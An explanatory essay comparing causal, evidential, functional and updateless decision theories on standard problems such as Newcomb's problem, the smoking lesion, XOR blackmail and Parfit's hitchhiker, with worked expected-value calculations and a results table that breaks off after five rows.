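# Comparing Decision Theories on Standard Problems, and the Risk of a Cherry-Picked Set

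## Decision theories and how a problem is used to test them

A decision theory is a rule for choosing an act based on an agent's beliefs and preferences. The leading theories recommend the same act in most everyday choices, so philosophers use invented problems where the recommendations differ to test which theory describes rational choice. They often use the same few problems, such as Newcomb's problem, Parfit's hitchhiker, and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each problem favors a different feature of a theory, so the choice of problems influences which theory performs best.

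In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only box B (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice, and put $1,000,000 in box B if it expected one-boxing or left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The predictor's past forecasts were right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all of this. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which introduced one of the theories below, uses these figures.

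### Expected utility and the rival theories

Utility is a number that measures how much the agent prefers an outcome. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act will lead to that outcome. In the calculations for Newcomb's problem, one dollar counts as one unit of utility.

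The first difficulty is with the words "lead to". *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. Whether she is going to pass or fail, she would rather not have studied. Not studying therefore dominates studying, meaning that it is better in every state she has listed. But she has overlooked that studying raises her chance of passing, say from 20% to 90%. Suppose her utilities are 1 for passing after studying, −8 for failing after studying, 5 for passing without studying, and −2 for failing without studying. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. Dominance is reliable only when the states are independent of the act.

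Independence can be causal or evidential. The exam case does not separate the two, because studying both causes passing and is evidence of passing. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act has no effect on the contents of box B but is excellent evidence about them. A problem is Newcomb-like when something outside the agent's causal control correlates with the agent's choice. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about which kind of independence matters, and each camp accuses the other of repeating the student's mistake.

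Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that, taken as evidence about the world, goes with the highest expected utility. That is the act *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(o | Act = a) · U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o | Act = a) is the ordinary conditional probability of that outcome given that the agent does *a*.

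Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility:

Σ P(o | do(Act = a)) · U(o)

The "do" is Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. The agent starts from a graph of what causes what, sets the act to *a*, and updates only the probabilities of things downstream of the act. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition causes both the forecast and the act, which is why the two match so well. Intervening on the act removes its link to the predisposition, so the probabilities of the forecast and the contents of box B don't change.

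Functional decision theory (FDT), the proposal of Yudkowsky and Soares, moves the intervention back a step. The agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would be best, counting every place where someone runs or predicts that procedure:

Σ P(o | do(Output = a)) · U(o)

Here "Output" is what the agent's decision procedure returns. The published formulas also include a term for the agent's observations, which drops out when there is nothing relevant to observe. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other to do so. If a predictor works from an accurate model of the agent's reasoning, its forecast likewise depends on the output of that reasoning, so an FDT agent who imagines a different output must also imagine a different forecast.

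Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is a forerunner of FDT. A UDT agent picks a policy, a rule that fixes what to do after each possible observation, and judges that policy from the standpoint before any observation. In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns nothing about box B before choosing, so picking the best policy amounts to picking the best act, and a UDT agent one-boxes.

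### The calculation

An evidential decision theorist needs the probability that box B is full given each act. With a 99% predictor these are 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, so the two acts are worth

one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and an EDT agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the value of one-boxing under EDT. That is a slip, and the same product appears correctly as $990,000 in their sum for FDT.) Very little hangs on the 99%. At 95% accuracy the textbook's figures are 950,000 against 51,000, in pounds. In general, if the predictor is right with probability q whichever act the agent chooses, one-boxing has the higher value whenever (2q − 1) × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means whenever q is above 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin is enough.

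EDT can calculate an expected value for one-boxing only if the agent gives one-boxing a probability above zero, because no one can condition on an event of probability zero. An agent already certain of two-boxing therefore has no value to calculate for one-boxing, and two-boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that certain refinements of EDT, by Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells, can produce two-boxing in this way. The figures above are for EDT without these refinements.

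For CDT, let p be the probability that box B is full. The act has no influence on p, so the same p goes into both sums:

one-boxing: p × $1,000,000

two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 whatever p is. If the agent thinks the box is almost surely full, with p at 0.99, two-boxing is worth $991,000 and one-boxing $990,000. A CDT agent with some self-knowledge will foresee that it will two-box, as the predictor did, and will put p near 0.01, which makes two-boxing worth $11,000 and one-boxing $10,000. So an EDT agent and a self-aware CDT agent agree that a two-boxer should expect $11,000. They disagree about what one-boxing would have been worth to that two-boxer. Under EDT it would have been worth $990,000, and under CDT $10,000, because the box would have been just as likely to be empty.

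FDT gives the same figures as EDT here, but for a different reason. Setting the output to "one box" changes both the act and the forecast, so box B is full with probability 0.99 and the act is worth $990,000. Setting the output to "both boxes" gives $11,000. The result depends on the forecast being made by modelling the agent's procedure. If the money in box B depended instead on a gene that is common among one-boxers, and nobody had modelled the agent's reasoning, the gene would not vary with the output. Then p would be the same in both sums, and an FDT agent would take both boxes, as a CDT agent would.

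One objection is that an FDT agent who knows all this is 99% sure that box B is full, so it could take the extra $1,000 as well. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agent must still consider what would follow from two-boxing. Under FDT, the procedure would then have had a different output, and the box would probably have been empty. This reply is consistent, but it requires the agent to reason about a procedure returning something that it does not in fact return, which is logically impossible if the procedure is deterministic. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general account of such reasoning, and that nobody yet knows how to construct the graph of what depends on a procedure's output, although Pearl has supplied methods for causal graphs. FDT's answers are therefore only as good as the graph that the analyst draws by hand, which is easy to draw for Newcomb's problem but may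 not be for other problems.

### Verdicts and winnings

With the sums done, there are two quite different ways to turn them into a test of the theories.

One way to test a decision theory on a problem is to ask whether its verdict, the act it recommends, seems rational. Much of the argument over Newcomb's problem takes this form. Defenders of two-boxing ask the reader to imagine a friend who can see into box B and wants the agent to get as much money as possible. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether box B is full or empty, and it seems odd to refuse advice that one can predict with certainty. Defenders of one-boxing point out that nearly all previous players who took one box left with a million, while nearly all who took both left with a thousand, and ask which group the reader would like to join. Both arguments appeal to a judgement about a single act.

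Altair (2013) is unusually open about the standard used in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*. The paper compares EDT and CDT with timeless decision theory, another forerunner of FDT, and counts a result as correct if it maximises expected utility. A footnote adds that expected utility "itself is judged in part by our intuition". In one case, a parasite makes people fond of cats and also makes some of them ill. Under EDT, an agent may have to give up adoring cats, because adoring them would be evidence of infection. Altair counts this as a failure, reasoning that everyone can see that avoiding cats cures nobody. The test therefore depends on readers sharing that intuition, as most probably will.

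The other way is to look at winnings, the average payoff that a theory's followers receive in the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "utility achieved", meaning what an agent would get on average by facing the problem repeatedly. Preston Greene has defended a similar "success-first" approach. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the collection *Newcomb's Problem*, this approach asks theorists to find out how effectively each decision theory, under idealised conditions, brings about what has ultimate value. Calculating the score doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what is rational, although the decision to use it may well.

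| Theory | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Verdict | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box | $990,000 |
| CDT | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box | $990,000 |

The two tests give much the same result for a reader who thinks one-boxing is rational, since EDT and FDT pass both. For a reader who thinks two-boxing is rational, the results differ sharply, because CDT gives the right verdict but its followers finish $979,000 behind. The tests can therefore rank the same theories in opposite orders on one problem, even when every number is agreed. Lewis, a two-boxer, answered the objection that two-boxers end up poorer in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), saying that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Whether that answer is good enough is a question about scoring by money.

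In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem. Of the 1,071 who did not skip the question or say they were unfamiliar with it, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes and 31% taking one, while 31% gave some other answer.

The answers of people without philosophical training are less stable. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two experiments with a game-show version, in which a machine has or has not already paid $1,000,000 into the contestant's bank account and the host now offers a further $1,000. In the first experiment, 84.8% of 99 participants refused the $1,000, the equivalent of one-boxing. In the second, 66.3% of 92 participants took it. For the second experiment, the researchers added a sentence saying that the machine gathers its information before the show, switched recruitment platforms,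 and increased the number of comprehension questions from two to four. The original two covered only the outcomes in which the machine is right. The researchers suspect that the extra questions caused most of the change by drawing attention to the outcomes in which it is wrong. That is plausible, but the experiments cannot confirm it because three things changed at once. Each experiment also excluded about 70% of its recruits for failing checks. Still, a swing of that size counts against treating untutored intuition as a fixed standard for verdicts.

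The experiments also complicate the idea that two-boxers feel pulled both ways. James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, holds that people feel "torn" because one-boxing would be welcome news even though two-boxing is the effective act. Participants imagined waking up unable to remember their choice and said which choice they would rather learn they had made. If Joyce is right, two-boxers should hope to learn that they had refused the $1,000, since that would be evidence that they had won the million. In the experiment with a two-boxing majority, 5 of the 61 two-boxers gave that answer. Perhaps most people do not distinguish welcome news from effective action until a philosopher explains the difference, or perhaps the participants were standing by the answer they had just given.

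### Where the practice came from

Newcomb, a physicist in California, devised the puzzle in 1960. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it from a mutual friend, Martin David Kruskal, at what Nozick called "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in the 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". The essay introduced the puzzle to philosophers, according to Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008).

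The essay mattered because the two principles in its title had both looked like common sense, yet an agent facing Newcomb's problem could not obey both. In the 1960s the decision theory most philosophers knew was Richard Jeffrey's, which uses probabilities conditional on the act, as in the formula for EDT above. The *Preface to this edition* (2016) of *Rational Decision and Causality* describes how Nozick set up the puzzle as a conflict between Jeffrey's theory and the principle of dominance. Nozick also tried the problem on other people. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* quotes his report that nearly everyone finds the answer obvious but that they "divide almost evenly" over what it is.

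Allan Gibbard and William Harper treated the conflict as one between two theories. Their 1978 paper "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility" compared Jeffrey's expected utility with a causal kind, which they built from statements about what would happen if the agent were to act. They defended two-boxing and supported the causal theory with further cases in which following the evidence looks foolish. Later papers have largely followed the same pattern of stating the formulas, applying them to a problem, and arguing that the rival theory's answer is worse.

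### What a comparison has to settle

On Newcomb's problem alone, EDT and FDT would tie and CDT would fall far behind, while on the cat-lover's problem alone, EDT would look bad. A comparison therefore needs a set of problems, and somebody has to choose it. Each problem must be specified fully enough that every theory faces the same situation. For example, "99% accurate" could describe the predictor's record with people in general or with people who reason like this agent, and an FDT agent cannot choose without knowing whether the forecast tracks the agent's procedure. The comparison also needs a score, such as verdicts or winnings. Some problems may have to be excluded as unfair, since one can always invent a predictor who pays only the followers of one theory. The remaining problems need weights, which determine how much each contributes to the overall score. Even if nobody sets weights,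 a plain average of winnings counts a problem with $1,000,000 at stake a thousand times as much as one with $1,000 at stake.

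## The standard problems and what each theory does in them

Most of the standard problems change one thing about Newcomb's problem. Some replace the predictor with a twin or a disease, some let the agent see the prediction before choosing, and in others each choice looks wrong as soon as the agent settles on it. As before, one dollar counts as one unit of utility.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin

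An agent and a psychological twin, who reasons from the same considerations to the same conclusion, must each cooperate or defect. They are in separate rooms and do not communicate. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing.

David Lewis showed in 1979 that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's, with cooperating in place of one-boxing and defecting in place of two-boxing. A CDT agent defects because its choice has no causal effect on the twin's, and defecting earns $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The twin also defects, and each leaves with $1,000. An EDT agent treats cooperating as evidence that the twin cooperates, so it values cooperating at $1,000,000 and defecting at $1,000. An FDT agent assigns the same values because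 it treats the choice as the output of one procedure that runs in both rooms. EDT and FDT agents therefore cooperate, as do their twins, and each leaves with $1,000,000.

The problem tests how a theory handles correlated choices. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers rely on the claim that the predictor rewards irrational people. They can't say that here, because the twin doesn't reward anyone, so the case for defecting has to rest on dominance alone. Many decision theorists accept the dominance argument.

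*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) illustrates the disagreement with a computer program that plays against an exact copy of itself. A programmer who can edit the agent after the copying should make it defect, because the edit doesn't change the copy. A programmer who writes the code before the copying should make it cooperate. CDT in effect treats the agent's own choice like the late edit, and FDT treats it like the original code. Soares and Fallenstein think cooperation is right even when the agent is already choosing, since one copy can't cooperate while the other defects. A causal decision theorist can agree that this combination is impossible and still deny that either copy's choice causes the other's.

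An EDT agent can cooperate with an imperfect twin, but how often the twin must match its choice depends heavily on the payoffs. Soares and Fallenstein use 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one defects. If the opponent matches the agent's choice with probability q, the agent values cooperating at 2q and defecting at 3 − 2q, so it cooperates only when q is above 0.75. With the million-dollar payoffs, a q above 0.5005 is enough. Against an opponent who matches 60% of the time, the agent would therefore cooperate for the large prizes and defect for the small ones.

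In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent who copies the agent's choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. With the smaller payoffs, cooperating still has the higher expected payoff, 1.6 compared with 1.4 for defecting. But an updateless or functional agent cooperates only if it can tell that the opponent's choice depends on the agent's algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein have no general method for recognising this dependence, and they ask whether an agent could still recognise it if the opponent's code were in a foreign programming language.

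### The smoking lesion

In the textbook form of this problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking itself does no harm. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion, values smoking at $1,000, and values not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. Altair's case of the parasite and the cats works the same way.

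To work out what an EDT agent does, Yudkowsky and Soares relabel Newcomb's problem. Refraining replaces one-boxing, smoking replaces two-boxing, and survival replaces a full box. If smoking correlates with death as strongly as two-boxing does with an empty box, refraining has an expected value of $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so an EDT agent refrains. A CDT agent holds the probability of cancer constant, finds smoking better by $1,000, and smokes.

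In the smoking lesion problem, FDT disagrees with EDT. The lesion, like the gene that could replace Newcomb's predictor, does not model the agent's reasoning, so an FDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does. The problem therefore tests whether a theory treats a correlation due to a common cause differently from one due to a prediction.

The average winnings differ greatly from EDT's two figures. Suppose that half of each theory's followers have the lesion. The other half survive whether or not they smoke, so refrainers average $500,000 and smokers $501,000. The $979,000 gap an EDT agent calculates between the two acts reflects the difference between people with the lesion and people without it. Refraining does not change which group someone is in, and it forgoes $1,000.

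Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that no rational agent could consistently both one-box and smoke. In each problem, a process beyond the agent's physical influence settles who gets the million, and the agent then decides whether to take a sure $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares answer by imagining a CDT agent who is offered two binding commitments, one to one-box that takes effect before the forecast and one not to smoke that takes effect before any cancer spreads. She will accept the commitment to one-box, because it causes the predictor to fill the box, and reject the commitment not to smoke, because it doesn't prevent cancer. So the two problems differ even by CDT's standards. This is a good answer to the analogy, though a two-boxer can still say that the difference stops mattering once the predictor has left.

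Some philosophers doubt that the smoking lesion is coherent, because an agent who notices a craving to smoke already has the evidence of the lesion that smoking would give her. Critics of EDT have therefore looked for a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help EDT.

### XOR blackmail

"XOR" means "exclusive or", where exactly one of two things is true. In the usual version, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She then receives a letter from a perfect predictor with a reputation for honesty, who has found out whether the rumour is true. The letter asks for $1,000 and explains that the predictor sends it only if exactly one of these is true: the house has no termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not pay.

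An EDT agent pays. Given the letter, paying means no termites and a loss of $1,000, while refusing means termites and a loss of $1,000,000. Perfect self-knowledge would not change her decision, because even an agent who is sure she will pay still treats refusing as evidence of termites. She avoids paying only if she assigns it a probability of zero.

A CDT agent refuses to pay, since paying cannot remove termites. An FDT agent also refuses, but the two disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each has refused and has termites. The CDT agent thinks that if she had paid, she would still have had the letter and the termites, at a total cost of $1,001,000, which implies that a perfect predictor made a mistake. The FDT agent thinks that if she had paid, the letter would never have come, and she would have had the termites anyway.

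It helps to compare policies before any letter arrives. Let t be the chance of an infestation. An agent with a policy of paying gets the letter exactly when her house is clean, so she pays with probability 1 − t. An agent with a policy of refusing gets it exactly when her house is infested. Their average losses are

paying: t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000

refusing: t × $1,000,000

Payers and refusers have the same chance of termites, t, but payers lose an extra (1 − t) × $1,000 on average. If t is 1%, payers lose $10,990 on average and refusers lose $10,000. The extra money changes only when the letter arrives. Payers receive it when they have no termites, which is 99% of the time, and refusers receive it when they do, which is 1% of the time. Each payer is right that nobody who pays on receiving this letter has termites, but paying does nothing to prevent them.

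The waste is greater in Soares and Fallenstein's original version. An artificial agent that trades shares faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter's sender asks for $100 million. The expected loss from the scandal is only $600,000. A policy of paying does not reduce that loss and adds an expected $99.6 million to it.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, accept XOR blackmail as evidence that EDT "manages the news", in Lewis's phrase, but they also offer a case that needs no exotic predictor. Captors have tossed a coin to decide whether to torture John. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with probability 90% if he is going to be tortured and 10% if he is not. On seeing red he may pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, and the captors then erase his memory. John is certain that he decides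 the same way every time he sees red. If he doesn't pay, a red light makes him 90% sure of torture. If he pays, the light may be red because he rigged it earlier, so his confidence is somewhere between 50% and 90%. EDT tells him to pay for this weaker evidence of torture, while CDT and FDT do not.

Isaacs and Levinstein think this case is stronger than XOR blackmail. It is more mundane in one respect, but the memory loss raises a dispute about how people should form beliefs when they do not know which round they are in. They acknowledge that on one position in that dispute, John gains no reassurance by paying and their argument fails. XOR blackmail does not depend on that dispute, so it remains the cleaner test of whether a theory recommends paying for good news.

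In *termite dilemma*, a wiki entry, Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail" because people do not normally use it for a case like this, where the letter-writer did not put the termites there. The theories split differently when the threat is real. In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from Soares and Fallenstein, a blackmailer starts a program that will publish secrets, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each party, unless the agent sends $1,000. The blackmailer starts it only after predicting that the agent will pay. CDT and EDT agents both pay, because the program is already running. An FDT agent refuses if the blackmailer's predictions are accurate enough. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment with probability 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. At any error rate above 0.1%, FDT recommends paying.

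### Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

CDT and EDT agree about real blackmail because of what the agent knows when it chooses. Parfit's hitchhiker tests this. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values survival at $1,000,000. Once in the city, the agent must decide whether to pay.

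A CDT agent sees nothing to gain by paying, since the rescue is over. An EDT agent doesn't either, because she already knows she is in the city, so paying would give her no new evidence about her survival and would leave her $1,000 poorer. Neither agent can honestly promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves both behind.

An FDT agent who has reached the city still asks which output of her procedure would have been best, counting the driver's reading of it in the desert. If death in the desert counts as zero, the two outputs are worth

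pay: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010

refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

She pays. These figures are also the average winnings, since CDT and EDT agents survive only when the driver misreads them.

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has almost the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it expects the agent to leave box A's $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full. Leaving the $1,000 corresponds to paying the driver, and the $1,000,000 corresponds to the lift.

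EDT recommends one-boxing when box B is opaque but two-boxing here, because it uses all the agent's evidence, including what the agent has just seen. When the box is opaque, the only reason to one-box is that doing so is evidence that the box is full. Once the agent has seen the money, the probability that the box is full is 1 given either act, so taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. Similarly, a hitchhiker who has seen the city is already certain of having been rescued, so paying provides no further evidence of rescue.

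An FDT agent treats "what I do on seeing a full box" as one output of its procedure, on which the prediction depends, rather than conditioning on the full box in this way. If the output is to take only box B, the average payoff is $990,010, because box B is full 99% of the time and the agent takes the $1,000 in the 1% of cases where it finds box B empty. If the output is to take both boxes, the average payoff is $11,000. So an FDT agent that sees the million in box B takes only that box and leaves the $1,000.

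Most people find that strange, yet many of them think the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that framing explains the difference. The hitchhiker story draws attention to death in the desert, while the other draws attention to loose cash, and cheating a rescuer also feels immoral. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. That seems right, but it counts against the intuition that one should pay the driver as much as the intuition that one should take both boxes.

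Their other arguments for one-boxing do not depend on intuition. CDT and EDT agents would both commit in advance to leaving the $1,000 if they could, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it is better to act that way without needing the commitment. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time and hold that it is rational. EDT has a further problem in a version that Isaacs and Levinstein describe, where the experimenters will reveal the contents of box B unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent pays because it foresees that if it sees the contents it will two-box, and that the predictor will have left the box empty. With a 99% accurate predictor, it would pay up to $979,000 not to see them. Isaacs and Levinstein consider this less damaging than John's case, because the payment at least stops the agent's later self from making a choice that the agent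 now regards as bad.

### Bomb

The policy of accepting a known loss looks most attractive in the hitchhiker and transparent-box problems, because the agent has already benefited from it. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) describes a case in which the agent has had only bad luck. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death if the agent takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if it predicted that the agent would take Right. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. It left a note saying that it predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

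CDT and EDT both recommend Right, which costs $100. FDT recommends Left because if the agent's procedure were to output Left, the simulation would almost certainly have done the same, so there would be no bomb and the agent would save $100.

If the agent values survival at $1,000,000, as in the hitchhiker problem, a policy of taking Left costs $1,000,000 × 10⁻²⁴ on average, far less than a cent, while taking Right costs $100 every time. If the predictor's error rate were above one in 10,000, however, Left would cost more than $100 on average and FDT would recommend Right.

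MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each act will bring should choose the act that brings the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect it. An FDT agent also violates the principle by paying the driver in the city or by leaving $1,000 in a transparent box. So Bomb illustrates the same feature of FDT that wins its agents extra money in those problems, but focuses on the one agent in a trillion trillion who is harmed by it.

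Abram Demski, a defender of updateless theories, replied in the comments that the right score is expected utility under the prior, meaning the probabilities that hold before the agent sees the note. By that standard, an agent who regrets the policy on seeing the bomb resembles a gambler who takes an excellent bet, loses, and then calls it irrational. The comparison is imperfect because the agent, unlike the gambler, still has a choice and can pay $100 to walk away. But the predictor almost always plants a bomb for an agent who would do that.

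MacAskill also doubts that the prior is the right standard. Someone who used to expect to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has learned by tasting that she prefers hummus, should choose hummus whatever her prior favoured. Demski replies that a policy can respond to evidence. Judged by the prior, "choose whichever you turn out to like" does better than "choose avocado", so an updateless agent also takes the hummus. This answers the sandwich example but doesn't settle Bomb, where the best policy by the prior differs from the best act given the evidence, and the disagreement is over which matters. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, adds that the story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb in Left, it would have taken Left, so an agent who does see a bomb knows that the predictor erred, and UDT recommends Right, as everyone else does.

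### Death in Damascus

CDT gives a steady answer in the problems so far, but not in one that Gibbard and Harper popularised. Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he dies if he and Death are in the same city. Death has already chosen his destination by perfectly predicting the man's choice. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000.

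The problem is easy for EDT and FDT, which both recommend staying. Wherever the man goes, Death will be there, so staying is worth $0 and fleeing is worth −$1,000.

A CDT agent holds Death's location constant while comparing the two acts, but what he believes about that location depends on what he expects to do. Let s be his probability that he will stay. Because Death predicts perfectly, s is also his probability that Death is in Damascus. Then

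stay: (1 − s) × $1,000,000

flee: s × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If he is 90% sure that he will stay, staying looks worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000, so he leans towards fleeing. But leaning towards fleeing is evidence that Death is in Aleppo. As s falls, staying starts to look better again. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe how Joyce's version of CDT handles this. The agent treats each result as new evidence, adjusts s gradually, and recalculates until the two acts look equally good. Setting the two lines equal gives

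2s × $1,000,000 = $1,001,000, so s = 0.5005

He ends up about 50.05% confident that he will stay. At that point each act looks worth $499,500 to him, although he knows he will die whatever he does.

Once the agent reaches this balance, Joyce permits either act, and Frank Arntzenius, who has a similar view, thinks CDT settles only what the agent should believe. Soares and Levinstein assume that the agent chooses by something like a mental coin flip, with odds that match his beliefs. Under that assumption, he flees 49.95% of the time and loses $499.50 on average, while an agent following EDT or FDT loses nothing. If he stays, as Joyce allows, he also loses nothing. So the agent's average loss under CDT depends partly on an assumption that is not part of Joyce's theory.

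A variant by Arif Ahmed gives a firmer result. Survival is now worth $1,000, fleeing is free, and a stranger offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death cannot predict how the coin will land, so choosing by it gives the agent an even chance of survival and an expected value of $499 after the price, whereas without it he is certain to die. EDT and FDT agents therefore buy the coin. A CDT agent who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city declines it, because he values staying and fleeing at $500 each.

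Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version of CDT might buy the coin, and they add a case that does not depend on Joyce's account of deliberation. In this case, the man can also climb Mount Olympus. Dying there is worth $500 after costs, because he talks with the gods, and surviving there is worth −$1. Surviving anywhere else is worth $1,000. CDT ranks both cities above the mountain wherever Death is, so every standard version of CDT rules the mountain out. A CDT agent dies in one of the cities with nothing, while EDT and FDT agents die on Olympus with $500.

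These problems test whether a theory can handle a choice that undermines itself. Arbital's online reference page *Newcomblike decision problems* describes the original story as one where "Whichever decision you actually make is the wrong one", which already assumes a causal view. For an FDT agent, staying is right, because if it had gone elsewhere, the entry in Death's book would have been different.

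### The psychopath button

Andy Egan's 2007 case has a similar instability, but most people find one of its options obviously foolish. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without psychopaths, but would much rather live in a world with them than die. She is confident that she is not a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it would not turn her into one, as Schwarz makes explicit.

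The story has no standard payoffs, so some illustrative ones are useful. Let pressing be worth 10 if she survives and −90 if she dies, with 0 for leaving the button alone. Suppose that 95% of people who would press are psychopaths and 4% of people who would not. If she thinks it very unlikely that she will press, she is about 5% confident that she is a psychopath. CDT uses that 5%:

press: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5

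This is better than 0, so CDT at first seems to recommend pressing. EDT uses the probability of being a psychopath given that she presses:

press: 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−90) = −85

An EDT agent leaves the button alone.

Joyce's procedure moderates CDT's answer. As the CDT agent becomes more inclined to press, she becomes more confident that she is a psychopath, and pressing looks worse. The two acts balance when that confidence reaches 10%, which with these figures happens when she is about 6.6% likely to press. Soares and Levinstein regard this as close to the right answer, since she almost always refrains. But if she chooses at random with those odds, she loses about 5.6 units on average because she occasionally presses.

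FDT's answer depends on what psychopathy is, and the one-paragraph story fits two readings. Soares and Levinstein treat psychopathy as a matter of what a person would do in various situations, which depends on the person's decision procedure. An FDT agent then reasons that if she pressed the button she would be a psychopath, so she always refrains. Soares and Levinstein also mention a reading on which psychopathy is a condition that partly controls the act, as a lesion might. The probability of being a psychopath would then not vary in the same simple way with the output of her decision procedure, and working out FDT's verdict would require specifying the condition further.

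Not everyone accepts that the button is a problem for CDT. *Smokers and psychos* argues that if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about Egan's cases too, and *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* also appeals to what causalists already accept about Newcomb problems. If it is correct to hold the contents of a box constant when choosing, it is hard to see why it would be wrong to hold one's own psychopathy constant. This argument protects CDT from the charge of inconsistency, but it gives a reader who is sure that pressing is foolish a reason to doubt two-boxing.

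Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that taking risk aversion into account might make the case less troubling for CDT. On the figures above, even at a constant 5% chance of death, pressing is a gamble between a modest gain and a catastrophe, and a cautious person might refuse it without thinking about evidence at all. The intuition against pressing may therefore be weaker evidence against CDT than Egan supposed.

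### Results on the standard problems

The table gives average winnings over everyone who enters a problem, including hitchhikers who never reach the city. It assumes that half of each theory's followers have the lesion, that 1% of houses have termites, and that survival is worth $1,000,000 in Bomb. For CDT in Death in Damascus and the psychopath button, it assumes that agents follow Joyce's procedure and use a coin to choose the act.

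| Problem | Feature tested | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Correlation through a forecast | Two boxes: $11,000 | One box: $990,000 | One box: $990,000 |
| Twin Prisoner's Dilemma | Correlated choices | Defect: $1,000 | Cooperate: $1,000,000 | Cooperate: $1,000,000 |
| Smoking lesion | Correlation through a common cause | Smoke: $501,000 | Refrain: $500,000 | Smoke: $501,000 |
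| XOR blackmail | Paying for good news | Refuse: −$10,000 | Pay: −$10,990 | Refuse: −$10,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Acting after receiving the benefit | Refuse: $10,000 | Refuse: $10,000 | Pay: $989,010 |
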